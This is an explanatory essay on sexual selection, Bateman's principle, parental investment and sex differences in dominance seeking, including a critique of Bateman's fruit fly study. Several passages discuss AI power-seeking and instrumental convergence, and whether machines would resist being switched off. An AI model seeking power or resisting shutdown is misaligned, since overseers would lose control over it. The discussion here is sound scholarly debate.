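# Sexual selection, reproductive skew and sex differences in dominance seeking

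## What does it mean to trace the drive for power to competition for mates?

In many animal species, males fight one another for rank more often and more dangerously than females do. The usual evolutionary explanation is that males who won got more mates and so had more offspring, which meant each generation descended mostly from males who had tried hard to win. Some writers extend this explanation to people and treat human ambition, especially men's, as a leftover from the same competition.

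The idea also appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argued that intelligence does not in itself include a wish to rule anyone, and that people who fear power-hungry machines project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto it. Critics, such as commenters in the forum thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, reply that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and power. This thesis is called instrumental convergence.

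### Fitness and selection

An organism's fitness is its success at passing on its genes. Biologists usually measure it through reproductive success, the number of surviving offspring an individual produces. Natural selection happens when inherited differences between individuals lead to differences in fitness, so that the traits of the more successful become more common. Sexual selection is the part of this process that arises from differences in success at getting mates or fertilisations. Janicke and Morrow (2019) describe it in *Sexual selection* as generally stronger in males, though in some species the roles reverse.

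In *The definition of sexual selection*, Shuker and Kvarnemo (2021) distinguish sexual selection from other kinds of selection by asking whether an animal's fitness would rise if it were simply given one extra mating. A low-ranking male chimpanzee's fitness would rise, since he is fertile and only the alpha male's policing keeps him away from females. Dominance among male chimpanzees is therefore sexually selected. A subordinate female meerkat would presumably gain nothing from an extra mating, because her rank is too low for her to breed in her group even if she has sperm. Higher rank would raise her fitness a great deal, but not by bringing her mates.

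Some biologists dislike this distinction. Clutton-Brock and Huchard (2013), in *Social competition and selection in males and females*, point to *Onthophagus* dung beetles, in which both sexes grow large horns and fight over the dung where females lay their eggs. A male who wins gets more matings and a female who wins lays more eggs, so the strict definition attributes similar horns to two different processes. Clutton-Brock and Huchard would rather drop the classification and compare how selection works in each sex. That may well be sensible for studying horns, but the strict definition, though awkward, is worth keeping when asking where the drive for power comes from. If every contest over something needed for breeding counted as sexual selection, the drive would come from sexual selection almost by definition.

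The beetles also show that the kind of selection at work depends on how winning a fight benefits the animal, not on what it fights over. A male may defend a patch of food because females come to it, and his competition for food is then part of sexual selection to the extent that it brings him matings.

### Dominance, status and power

Dominance is priority over others that an individual wins and keeps by force or threat. The scientific study of it began with hens. Strauss, Curley and colleagues recount in *The centennial of the pecking order* (2022) that Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe started recording which chickens pecked which when he was ten, and published the result in 1922. The hens formed an order, with "despots" that could peck all the others at the top and hens that all the others pecked at the bottom. These were females competing for food rather than mates, which fits poorly with the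 idea that dominance is a male speciality.

The standard modern definition makes dominance a property of a pair. Two animals meet in repeated hostile encounters, the same one keeps winning, and the other comes to yield instead of escalating. The definition leaves out mating success and access to food, which primatologists often used as stand-ins for dominance in the mid-twentieth century, because studies showed that aggression, copulation and feeding were often only loosely correlated. Measuring rank by matings also makes the claim that rank brings matings circular.

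Status is rank in a group, whether it is based on dominance or on freely given respect. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* summarises the scheme of Henrich and Gil-White, who used "prestige" for status based on respect, which people give to someone skilled or knowledgeable because they want to learn from that person. Power is control over resources or over what others do, however someone gained it, so a hated landlord can have power without prestige.

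Psychologists often use "status" to mean respect alone. In *Power, status, and hierarchy*, van Kleef and Cheng (2020) cite a review suggesting that women have a greater desire for rank based on status in this sense, and men for rank based on power. The size and direction of a sex difference in "wanting rank" could therefore depend on which term the researcher uses. Applying findings about animals to people also requires a separate argument, since Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, consider it unclear whether human hierarchies share an origin with dominance in other species.

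### Why a motive exists and what the motive is

Evolutionary claims about motives are easy to misread as claims about what people secretly want. In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) distinguish "ultimate" explanations of why a behaviour exists from "proximate" explanations of how it works. One of their examples, which *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?* takes up, is a crying baby. The ultimate explanation is that crying signals the baby's needs, while the proximate explanation involves causes such as hunger or cold. The baby cries without any understanding of parental care.

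Competition for mates could have produced the desire for rank even if people don't seek rank in order to have children. A man who wants a promotion may not want children, and may even take steps to avoid having them. If his ancestors left more descendants because they enjoyed outranking people, he needed to inherit only that enjoyment. Van Kleef and Cheng list the benefits for which people desire higher rank, such as autonomy, self-esteem, social acceptance and access to resources. The absence of offspring from their list is not evidence against an origin in competition for mates. Nor does a man who runs for office to impress women confirm the theory, because he may have worked out for himself that office impresses them.

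### Three explanations

The first explanation, the mating account, is that males evolved an appetite for power because rank brought them mates. *Married women with children experience greater intrasexual competition than their male counterparts* gives two reasons for this. Males have more to gain from beating their rivals, because reproductive success varies more among them and a male who loses may leave no offspring. They also have less to lose, because offspring usually depend more on their mother's survival than on their father's. The argument about gains draws on work by Angus Bateman and Robert Trivers on why extra mates are worth more to one sex than to the other. The argument about losses is separate and concerns the consequences of injury or death for a parent.

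Even if both halves are right, competition for mates need not be a struggle for rank. Shuker and Kvarnemo list several other forms, such as finding mates faster than rivals do, outlasting them over a breeding season, being more attractive, or producing more sperm. Female glow-worms compete for males by glowing. Making others back down helps an animal mainly in direct contests, so the mating account works only if human ancestors competed in that way.

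Some evidence comes from the Tsimane, who live by foraging and farming in lowland Bolivia. Researchers with *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* found that men who could win physical confrontations had more children within marriage for their age. Men with prestige also had more children, and fewer of those children died. Both groups had more extramarital affairs. The affairs fit the mating account, but the lower child mortality does not obviously fit it. Status seemed to increase fitness most through the choice of wife, since prestigious men married women who began having children earlier. That is a mating advantage, but it went to the prestigious men rather than the physically dominant ones. These findings describe the benefits of rank in one present-day society, so they are only weak evidence of how the desire for rank arose.

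On the resource account, the drive for power evolved in either sex wherever control of contested resources raised survival or reproduction. Mates are one such resource, so the mating account is a special case of this one, and the disagreement is over whether competition for mates was the main cause. Clutton-Brock and Huchard give the example of spotted hyenas, in which high-ranking females get priority at kills, breed at younger ages, wean their young faster and produce more surviving offspring than low-ranking ones. Reindeer antlers are a smaller example. According to *The history of sexual selection research*, they are a product of sexual selection in males, while females use theirs to compete for feeding sites.

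On the instrumental account, any capable agent with goals works out that power would help and seeks it as a means, even without an evolved appetite for it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers an agent whose final goals are unknown, so that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option leads to a single outcome for certain, and the other lets the agent choose later among the remaining three. If there are no ties, the chance that the second option includes the agent's favourite is three in four. An observer who knows nothing about what the agent wants should still expect it to take the option with more control.

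Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but also proves that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is firmer for those with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different objection, that an agent may not pursue something even though it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This objection seems right as far as it goes, and it means that the instrumental account yields a prediction only when combined with some assumption about what else the agent cares about.

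Someone with an evolved appetite for power may cling to it after it stops doing them any good, whereas an agent that wants power purely as a means should give it up at that point.

### What each account predicts

| Case | Mating account | Resource account | Instrumental account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females, where males compete for mates | Weak drive for rank | Strong drive wherever rank brings food, space or safer young | Depends on goals and foresight, not on sex |
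| Species where females compete for males | Stronger drive in females | Stronger drive in females if male care is scarce; a drive in both sexes if both need territory | No reversal from mating roles alone |
| Sterile workers | No drive | Fights over food and land that help fertile relatives breed | No drive without the ability to plan |
| Machines | No drive, unless builders put one in | No drive, unless machines compete to survive or multiply | Drive in capable agents whose goals power would serve |

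The predictions for females are less firm than they appear in the table. Sons and daughters inherit mostly the same genes, so a desire for rank that spread because it helped males could also appear in females as a by-product. A mild drive in females is therefore compatible with the mating account, but a strong one that clearly improves their reproductive success, as in the hyenas, is harder to explain.

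Species in which females compete for males are a poor way to separate the mating account from the resource account. In the pipefish *Syngnathus typhle*, the male carries the embryos in a pouch, and females produce almost twice as many eggs as the males can care for. Shuker and Kvarnemo point out that these females compete for sperm and for care at the same time, so both accounts predict competitive females. Such species can, however, test whether the drive comes with being male, whatever the mating system.

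Sterile workers are a more useful case because they have no mates to win, and their behaviour can evolve only through its effects on relatives who breed. If they fight over territory, competition for mates cannot be the only source of such fighting.

The resource account is roughly as reassuring about machines as the mating account is. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) argues that self-interest belongs to things that want to reproduce, and that computers don't mind being switched off. His argument doesn't mention or depend on males or mates.

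Animals can help decide between the mating and resource accounts, because species differ in which sex competes and for what. They bear only indirectly on the instrumental account, because every animal evolved. A chimpanzee who gathers allies before challenging the alpha male may be planning, but he also has inherited appetites, and nobody can observe how he would behave without them. Intelligent animals without hierarchies are hard to interpret for the same reason. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* cites female Asian elephants, which live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. They are decent evidence that intelligence doesn't produce dominance in every species that has it. But rank may bring an elephant very little, or an evolved sociability may restrain her, and neither need be true of something that never evolved.

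The three accounts can also all be true. A minister who wants a bigger department may have inherited a desire for rank from men who won mates through it and from women who fed their children through it. She may also have worked out that her policy needs the budget. Evidence for one source is therefore not evidence against the others. Even if we had conclusive proof that rank brought ancestral men more mates, we still wouldn't know how much of the drive would remain in a creature or machine with no mates to compete for.

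## Why would males compete for mates more than females do?

The mating account only works if extra mates benefit males more than females. In 1871, Charles Darwin noted that males of many species carry elaborate weapons or ornaments that don't seem to help them survive. He attributed these to competition within one sex, either for chances to breed or to attract the other sex (Clutton-Brock, 2007). He added that the competitors were usually male and the choosers usually female, but he had no general theory of why. Biologists have since developed one, though they still disagree about parts of it.

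### Eggs, sperm and extra matings

The theory starts from anisogamy, the difference in size between male and female sex cells. Females are by definition the sex that makes the larger ones. Small cells take fewer resources to make, so males make far more of them. Lehtonen and Parker (2024), in *The correlation between anisogamy and sexual selection intensity*, illustrate this with a population that has equal numbers of males and females, where each female makes 10 eggs and each male makes 1,000 sperm. Even if every egg is fertilized, 99% of the sperm go to waste. A male can fertilize all of a female's eggs in one mating and still have plenty of sperm for the next female.

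In 1948, after an experiment on fruit flies, the geneticist Angus Bateman argued that a male's number of offspring should increase with his number of matings, while a female's should depend on how many eggs she can make. Biologists now call the slope of reproductive success on number of mates the Bateman gradient, and his claim was that this slope is steeper in males. The argument doesn't depend on the fruit fly experiment, which critics have attacked.

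The argument that males gain more from extra matings because they make more sex cells lacked a mathematical basis until Lehtonen (2022), in *Bateman gradients from first principles*, derived the gradients from the numbers of eggs and sperm. Henshaw, Jones and Schärer (2022), in *Anisogamy explains why males benefit more from additional matings*, explain how the models work. In the simplest, everyone spawns in pairs at a nest, except for one unusual individual who brings extra partners to the nest. If sperm find eggs easily, an unusual female gains nothing, because her first male could fertilise all her eggs, while an unusual male gains another batch of eggs with each extra female. If sperm and eggs often miss each other, both sexes benefit from having more of the other sex's cells nearby, but the male also has surplus sperm to fertilise the extra eggs, so his gradient stays steeper.

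A second model has no nest, and individuals can spread their sex cells over more spawning groups. Suppose a typical group contains four eggs and eight sperm, four of them from one male. If he visits twice as many groups and leaves half as many sperm in each, the groups he visits each contain four eggs and only six sperm. His sperm compete less with one another, so he fathers more young. Females gain almost nothing by spreading their eggs, because the eggs were hardly competing for sperm.

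The result can fail when fertilisation happens inside the female, sperm are few and most eggs go unfertilised. A female then needs several males to fertilise her eggs, and her gradient can be steeper than a male's. Henshaw and colleagues doubt that this matters much in nature, because such severe sperm shortages are probably rare in animals with internal fertilisation. A bigger limitation is that, in the models, the unusual individual gives up nothing to get its extra mates, and males contribute only sperm to their young.

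*Degree of anisogamy is unrelated to the intensity of sexual selection* compared 64 species and found no relationship between the size difference between eggs and sperm (anisogamy) and the strength of sexual selection. Lehtonen and Parker reply that the theory doesn't imply one. If a female has 10 eggs, raising a male's sperm from 10 to 100 increases the unused share from zero to 90%, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds only nine percentage points. Most animals are far beyond that range, so the degree of anisogamy should hardly matter once it is present. This seems right, although it makes the theory harder to test, since nearly all animals are anisogamous.

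### Parental investment

In many species, producing eggs takes much less from a parent than pregnancy, feeding and protection do. Trivers (1972), in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, therefore widened Bateman's argument from sex cells to parental investment, which covers anything a parent does for one offspring that reduces what it can do for others. He measured investment by that reduction rather than by energy. A bird that defends its nest against a predator may use very little energy, but its investment is large because it could die. Searching for mates and fighting rivals don't count as parental investment.

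Each offspring has one mother and one father, so males and females must produce the same total number of offspring. If females invest more in each one, the supply of female investment limits how many offspring the population can produce. A male can increase his share of them by mating with several females in turn and leaving most of the investment to each female. Other males can do the same, so males compete for females.

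By the same reasoning, females should compete for males in species where fathers invest much more than mothers, and Trivers cited birds and fish in which this seems to happen.

Trivers also saw that a modest difference in investment might not lead males to seek several mates. Suppose a father supplies somewhat less than a mother does, but more than half as much. He may not have enough for two broods, and he can't care for just part of the second one if no other male will care for the rest. He may then leave more offspring by staying with one female. This matters for humans because fathers vary widely in what they provide. Copulation may require almost nothing of a man and commit a woman to nine months of pregnancy, but if the child also needs years of his help, a second family becomes a substantial investment for him.

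### Waiting for a mate

Later biologists restated the theory in terms of time. An animal is either available to mate or busy with something else, such as making eggs, recovering or raising young. Its potential reproductive rate is how fast it could produce offspring if it never had to wait for a mate. The operational sex ratio is the ratio of males to females among animals ready to mate.

An invented species shows how these fit together. It has equal numbers of adult males and females. After mating, a female is unavailable for 95 days and then waits 5 days for her next mate, so she mates once every 100 days. A male needs only 10 days to recover, so males could breed more than nine times as fast as females if mates were unlimited. But every mating involves one male and one female, and the sexes are equally common, so males must also average one mating every 100 days and spend the other 90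 days waiting. On any given day, 90% of the males and 5% of the females are available, which gives an operational sex ratio of 18.

When eighteen males are waiting for each available female, they often fight, but having so many rivals can also make fighting them all pointless. Kokko and Jennions (2008), in *Parental investment, sexual selection and sex ratios*, describe the European bitterling, a fish whose large males normally hold territories and spawn in pairs. When males become very numerous, the large ones give up their territories and join smaller males in group spawning, and size then matters less. In common lizards, selection for large males became weaker when experimenters changed a population from mostly female to mostly male.

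### One father and one mother

Trivers also argued that females usually do the caring because a female's larger investment in the egg "commits her to additional investment", since she has more to lose if the young die. Kokko and Jennions object that this is the Concorde fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because one has already invested a lot in it. Selection favours behaviour for its future effects on fitness, regardless of past investment. In principle, a female should be equally willing to care for her own newborn or a newborn full brother, since she is equally related to both and the future benefit is the same, even though she has invested nothing in the brother.

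The average male can't replace lost young faster than the average female either, although a more careful version of the argument assumes he can. In the invented species, a male who abandons his brood has to wait 90 days for another mate, and his high potential reproductive rate doesn't help him until he has one. The underlying rule, which Kokko and Jennions call the Fisher condition, is that each child has one father and one mother. With equal numbers of males and females, males therefore can't reproduce faster on average.

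They also reject the argument that males are too busy competing to care for their young. A male who faces many rivals could fight harder, but he could also guard his mate or help his young survive. Biologists have used intense competition to explain both why males seek more mates and why they stop at one. For example, male white widow spiders put all their reproductive effort into a single female, often breaking off the tips of their sex organs, and some researchers attribute this to intense competition for females.

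Kokko and Jennions accept that greater investment by females before mating leads to stronger sexual selection on males. But past investment can't explain how a small difference between egg and sperm grew into a large difference in care, which in turn led males to compete much more than females in many mammals.

They suggest two reasons why males might care for their young less than females do. First, if females mate with several males, any one male has fewer offspring in a brood than the mother does, so he gains less by caring for it. Second, males who have young to abandon can be better than average at getting mates. If only large males ever mate, every father is large and can expect to mate again sooner than the typical available male. They calculate that with ten available males per available female, a father's mating prospects must be at least ten times the average before selection favours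 his leaving earlier than the mother.

Kokko and Jennions predicted that, without such causes, the queue would push males back towards equal care. Fromhage and Jennions (2016), in *Coevolution of parental investment and sexually selected traits drives sex-role divergence*, found that this model wrongly treated each day of caring as a lost mating opportunity. In a stable population, rejoining the queue is worth as much next month as it is today, so the only disadvantage of caring is the risk of dying before rejoining. In the corrected model, selection determines how much care the young receive in total but not which parent gives it, and a slight difference between the sexes is enough to leave one of them caring alone.

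The gap in care between the sexes widens further when competitiveness can also evolve. The sex that cares less gains more from traits that help it attract mates or beat rivals. Those traits are dangerous to carry and make the animal more likely to die while caring, so that sex evolves to care even less. Trivers's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason than the one he gave.

*Transient polymorphisms in parental care strategies drive divergence of sex roles* (Long and Weissing, 2023) found in computer simulations that sex roles can diverge even when the sexes start out the same. In populations with random mating and initially equal care, one sex always ended up providing nearly all the care, and in half of the runs it was the males. When the simulations included mate choice, the division of care evolved first and sexual selection followed. Anisogamy might therefore do little more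 than make females the more likely carers. Comparative data suggest that sexual selection plays a larger part. In *Demographic causes and social consequences of adult sex ratio variation*, the link between the adult sex ratio and unequal care disappeared once the analysis included mate choice. However, correlations across living species can't easily establish which came first. The mating account of power doesn't depend on the order, because it requires only that extra mates brought ancestral males more offspring and that competing brought them extra mates.

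### Measuring the competition

Biologists use three measures to compare how much each sex stands to gain or lose by competing for mates. Two of them are based on variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

- Opportunity for selection: *I* = variance in reproductive success ÷ (mean reproductive success)²
- Opportunity for sexual selection: *Is* = variance in number of mates ÷ (mean number of mates)²
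- Bateman gradient = covariance of mates and offspring ÷ variance in number of mates

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The gradient comes out as a number of offspring per additional mate. Consider a group of ten females and ten males:

| Animals | How many | Mates each | Offspring each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Most successful male | 1 | 6 | 24 |
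| Males with one mate | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Males without a mate | 5 | 0 | 0 |

There are 40 offspring, so males average four each, just as females do. The top male is 20 above that mean, and each of the five unmated males is four below it. The squared distances sum to 400 + 80 = 480, which gives a variance of 48 across ten males. Dividing by the squared mean of 16 gives an *I* of 3. The mean number of mates is one and the variance is 3, so *Is* is also 3. The covariance between mates and offspring is 12, and dividing it by the variance in mates gives a Bateman gradient of four offspring per mate.

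For the females, *I* and *Is* are both zero. Their Bateman gradient is undefined because every female has exactly one mate, so there is no variation from which to estimate a slope. To find out whether a second mate would help a female, researchers would have to observe females with different numbers of mates or, better, supply the extra mates in an experiment. Observation alone can mislead because, as Janicke, Häderer and colleagues (2016) warn in *Darwinian sex roles confirmed across the animal kingdom*, the slope may partly reflect differences in quality, for instance if the most fertile females also attract the most males.

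Janicke and colleagues also stress that *I* and *Is* are upper limits, since they show how strong selection could be if some inherited trait accounted for all the differences in success.

### What luck can do

Now suppose that each female picks one of the ten males at random. The average male still gets one mate, but some get two or three and about a third get none. The expected *Is* is 0.9, and it approaches 1 in a large population. Since each mating still produces four offspring, *I* is the same as *Is*, and the Bateman gradient is still four. Males would differ from females on all the usual measures without any sexual selection.

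Chance alone produces a higher *Is* when mates are scarce. If mates are distributed at random in a large population, the variance in number of mates roughly equals the mean, so *Is* is about one divided by the mean. With one female for every two males, chance gives an *Is* of about 2. A higher *Is* in a population with a more male-biased operational sex ratio may therefore be partly a mathematical artifact.

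Chance also affects males who have a real advantage. Klug and Stone (2021), in *More than just noise*, consider five males, two of whom have a trait that females require, and five females who mate once each. An even split would give both favoured males 2.5 mates and an *Is* of 1.5. But the number of mates must be whole, so one male gets three and the other two, which raises *Is* to 1.6 even though the trait is no more useful.

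This problem occurs in real data. The simulations in *Disentangling the causes of temporal variation in the opportunity for sexual selection* assumed random mating and often produced about as much variation as field workers had observed, especially early in a study. In squirrel monkeys, the variation among males exceeded the random range by the third day because the largest male obtained 70% of the copulations. Luck is also a poor explanation for the top male in the table. If females were assigned at random, some male would get six or more of the ten only about once in 700 tries.

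### From variance to motive

Ruling out luck doesn't show that the winner won by being aggressive. He may have grown up beside the only water hole. Klug and Stone measure selection on a particular trait by its selection differential, the covariance between having the trait and relative mating success. Suppose two of the ten males in the table pick fights. If they are the top male and one of the unmated males, they average three mates, compared with one for all ten males, and the differential is 0.4. If they are two of the males with one mate each, it is zero. *Is* equals 3 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether males that pick fights get more mates.

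Even a large differential changes the next generation only if the trait is heritable and matings lead to offspring. If the fighters were aggressive because they had been well fed as infants, their sons would be no more aggressive than anyone else's. Heritable differences must exist while selection acts, but they needn't last. Once nearly every male has inherited a tendency to fight, the remaining differences may be mostly environmental, so low heritability today would not be evidence against the theory.

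Competing must also gain an animal more offspring than it loses. Imagine that fighting kills half of the males who try it before they can breed, and that the survivors get three times as many mates as males who don't fight. If a male who doesn't fight averages one mate and four offspring, a fighter can expect half of twelve, which is six. A female who took the same risk for extra mates would cut her expected offspring from four to two, assuming one male is enough to fertilise her eggs. This is why Henshaw and colleagues expect males to accept greater losses in the competition for mates. A Bateman gradient leaves out the benefits of getting food and keeping young safe, so females may still gain from taking risks for those.

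The fighters' advantage also shrinks as they become common. When every male fights, there are still only ten females for the ten males who started out, so the average male is back to one mate. Each has taken a serious risk of death for no average gain, yet a male who refused to fight would do even worse. A strong drive to compete can therefore persist in males even though they would all do just as well without it. A small male who would almost certainly lose has little reason to fight, so selection could favour a drive that increases with the chance of winning over one that is equally strong in every male.

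## Does the evidence support Bateman's principle?

Bateman's principle is the claim that extra mates raise a male's reproductive success more than a female's. Bateman also predicted that males would vary more than females in their numbers of mates and offspring. For decades, his 1948 experiment on fruit flies was the standard evidence for these claims. The experiment was badly flawed, but later experiments and comparisons across species support a milder version of his conclusions.

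### The fruit fly experiment

Bateman put three males and three females, or five of each, into each small milk bottle and left them for three or four days. He had no genetic test for parentage, so he used flies with visible mutations, such as curled wings or plum-coloured eyes. No two flies in a bottle carried the same mutation. Each fly had one mutant and one normal copy of its gene, so it passed the mutation to about half of its offspring.

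If a curly-winged female mated with a plum-eyed male, about a quarter of their young should have had both mutations, a quarter only the mother's, a quarter only the father's and a quarter neither. A young fly with both mutations proved that those two had mated. Bateman counted each fly's mates using only these double mutants, but counted its offspring using all the young that carried its mutation. He left no record of how the flies behaved.

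Bateman ran the bottles in six series and split three of them in two according to which mutations the mothers carried, which gave nine comparisons between the sexes. In all nine, males varied more than females in number of mates and number of offspring. Their variance in number of offspring was about 1.6 to 8 times as large as females'.

Bateman then drew two graphs of the number of offspring against the number of mates. In the graph for series 5 and 6, males with more mates had more offspring, but females with several mates had no more than females with one. In the graph for series 1 to 4, females with more mates had more offspring too. His only stated reason for separating the series was that 5 and 6 "differed somewhat from the rest". Textbooks mostly reprinted the graph for series 5 and 6.

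### Statistical faults

Snyder and Gowaty (2007), in *A Reappraisal of Bateman's Classic Study of Intrasexual Selection*, found a series of problems while preparing to repeat the experiment. The main statistical problem is that Bateman treated every fly as an independent observation. Flies in the same bottle share the same few partners, so one male's success is often another's failure. Series 3 had nine bottles with three males in each, and Bateman analysed it as if he had 27 independent males. Snyder and Gowaty treated each bottle as one observation instead. Bateman had reported a significant sex difference in the variance of offspring number in eight of nine comparisons, but only two remained significant after this correction. He hadn't tested for a sex difference in the variance of mate number, and when Snyder and Gowaty did, only two of the nine comparisons were significant.

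Several weak results in the same direction can together be strong evidence, and when Snyder and Gowaty combined the nine tests, males varied significantly more than females in both mates and offspring. They also combined the data from the two graphs. Each extra mate was associated with about 28.5 more offspring for a male and 20.8 more for a female, and the margin of error around the female figure just reached the male one. If Bateman had plotted his data on a single graph, they would have looked like early evidence that females benefit from having several mates.

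Some of the females were also too young. Female fruit flies mature at about four days old, and Bateman put some in with the males at one day old and removed them three days later. These females had little chance to mate twice, which would have made females look more alike than they are.

A more serious problem is that chance could have produced the sex difference in Bateman's data. Snyder and Gowaty simulated bottles in which flies mated at random, with males ready to mate again after an hour and females after 36 hours. The variance in number of mates was about 3.1 times as large among males as among females, compared with an average of 2.9 times in Bateman's data. No simulated male was a better competitor than any other. But the simulated sexes differed only because males were ready to mate again much sooner, and the theory starts from that difference. The simulation is therefore good evidence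 against treating Bateman's variances as a sign of rivalry among males, but it doesn't show that males and females vary equally.

### Offspring that died

Bateman's method works only if flies with two mutations survive as well as the rest. Gowaty, Kim and Anderson (2012), in *No evidence of sexual selection in a repetition of Bateman's classic study*, repeated his experiment with 46 bottles and his way of assigning parents. Only 15% of the 8,093 offspring were double mutants, instead of the expected 25%. In addition, 45% carried a father's mutation and 41% a mother's, which would mean that more offspring had a father than had a mother, an impossible result.

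To test whether competition for mates could explain the shortage, they also kept flies in single pairs. Double mutants were still too rare, at about 20%, so many had evidently died before anyone could count them.

Each missing double mutant could mean an uncounted mating. In the repetition, 43 males and 21 females appeared to have no mates, but 15 of those males had 245 identifiable offspring between them, and four of the females had 17. The method therefore wrongly counted more males than females as mateless, which would exaggerate the sex difference in mates. It may not account for the whole difference, since 28 males and 17 females had no identifiable offspring. The paper's title still overstates its result. Gowaty and her coauthors showed that Bateman's method can't measure mating reliably, which leaves open whether sexual selection occurred in the bottles.

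### Bateman's notebooks

In 2011 Thierry Hoquet found Bateman's handwritten notes in an archive in Norwich. The notes cover 65 bottles and allowed researchers to check each one for missing double mutants. *Bateman's Data* (Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty, 2020) rejected 27 of the bottles as unreliable, including all of series 6. The famous graph in which females gain nothing from a second mate therefore relied heavily on unreliable data.

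They found a significant sex difference in the variance of offspring number in four of the 38 remaining bottles, in the variance of mate number in one, and in the Bateman gradient in none. They concluded that the data are inconsistent with Bateman's principles.

That conclusion is too strong, because a test on a single bottle can detect only very large differences. With three flies of each sex, the variance among males has to be 39 times the variance among females for the difference to be significant on the usual test. In one bottle it was almost 38 times as large, and the result was recorded as no difference. Hoquet and colleagues acknowledge that the samples may have been too small.

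Their own figures look quite different when one counts which sex varied more in each bottle. Males varied more in number of offspring in 32 of the 38. If each sex were equally likely to vary more, males would do so in at least 32 bottles about once in 80,000 tries. For number of mates, males varied more in 26 bottles and females in three, with nine ties. Young females don't seem to be the whole explanation, since males varied more in offspring in five of the six sound bottles where all the flies started at six days old.

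Hoquet and colleagues argue against combining bottles, because flies in different bottles can't compete with or choose one another. This is a good reason not to pool all the flies, but it doesn't apply to the count, which compares males only with females from the same bottle. Still, the count can't distinguish the effects of rivalry from those of the random mating that Snyder and Gowaty simulated.

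### A cleaner experiment

Davies, Janicke and Morrow (2023), in *Evidence for stronger sexual selection in males than in females*, redesigned the experiment to avoid these faults. They measured normal flies rather than mutants, and the other flies in each group carried only a brown-eye marker, bred into the stock in a way that avoided the deaths. They also watched the flies mate instead of inferring matings from the offspring. Males varied significantly more than females in their numbers of mates and offspring, and their Bateman gradient was significantly steeper.

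This experiment provides much better evidence than Bateman's. It confirms the sex difference in the species he used, but few of the females mated again, so it provides little information about what a female gains from mating with a second or third male.

*A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection* (2025), another fruit fly experiment, also found stronger sexual selection in males. When males outnumbered females, reproductive success varied more among the males, but their Bateman gradient didn't change. Comparisons with simulated random mating suggested that chance could explain the extra variance. A surplus of males may therefore increase the number of unsuccessful males without making competitive ability more useful.

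### Across the animal kingdom

Bateman studied one species of fruit fly but thought his principle applied to nearly all species. The broadest test is the meta-analysis by Janicke and colleagues, which combined 72 studies of 66 species and left out Bateman's own. They included only studies that measured both sexes. A positive number in the table means the measure was higher in males.

| Measure | Average sex difference | Standard error | P-value |
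|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for selection (*I*), from offspring | 0.432 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Opportunity for sexual selection (*Is*), from mates | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.343 |
| Bateman gradient | 0.344 | 0.162 | 0.033 |

The numbers for *I* and *Is* are logarithms of a ratio between the sexes. Converted to ordinary ratios, they mean that *I* was typically about 2.4 times as large in males, with a margin of error from barely above 1 to 5. *Is* was about 1.35 times as large, with a margin from 0.7 to 2.5, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a large one. The figure for the gradient is in standardised units and is a small to medium effect by the usual conventions.

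Males varied more than females in number of offspring, but not clearly in number of mates. This could happen if each extra mate adds more offspring for a male than for a female. For example, if both sexes vary equally in number of mates, but each extra mate brings a male four offspring and a female one, males will vary more in offspring. Competition can also continue after mating, since some males' sperm fertilise more of the eggs, and Janicke and colleagues suspect that this adds to the difference. Measurement error may also contribute, because researchers often identify the fathers of only some of the young, which adds random variation to the male totals. Later studies suggest that this can change the size of the sex difference but not its direction.

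The unclear result for *Is* matters for the mating account of power, which assumes that many males fail to mate at all. Janicke and colleagues warn against reading much into it, because biologists disagree about how well *Is* reflects sexual selection. They also think their overall test was conservative, since researchers like to study species with reversed sex roles as exceptions to the rule. They may be right, but researchers also like to study species whose males compete spectacularly, so the sample could be biased in either direction.

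The results varied widely around these averages. If every study were estimating the same true difference in *I*, a standard measure of disagreement among the results would be around 80, but it was 731. Species in which only the mother cares for the young had a stronger male bias, as Trivers's theory predicts, but patterns of care explained only 20% of the variation for *I*, 15% for *Is* and 32% for the gradient.

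*I* includes natural selection as well as sexual selection. *Stronger net selection on males across animals* (Winkler, Moiron and colleagues, 2021) compared species on the combined effect of both and again found stronger selection on males.

### Females gain from extra mates too

Bateman's stronger claim, that a female's reproductive success depends on her eggs and hardly at all on her number of mates, has less support. *Sexual selection in females and the evolution of polyandry* (Fromonteil, Marie-Orleach and colleagues, 2023) combines 120 estimates of the female Bateman gradient from 77 species. The average correlation between a female's number of mates and her number of offspring was 0.38, so number of mates was associated with about 14% of the variation in number of offspring.

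Part of that correlation arises simply because a female who never mates usually has no young. Including unmated females therefore raises the figure even if a second mate brings no benefit. When Fromonteil and colleagues used only estimates that left out unmated females, the correlation was 0.33, so additional mates seem to matter too. Comparative studies of insects and birds suggest that the main benefits are direct ones, such as food, territory or care provided by the males. The correlation was stronger in species where more of the females had several mates.

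These results are compatible with a steeper gradient in males. They also don't show that females compete for mates, because animals have a reason to compete only when mates are hard to get. If males benefit even more from mating, a female can usually find another partner.

### Do the gradients measure what they seem to?

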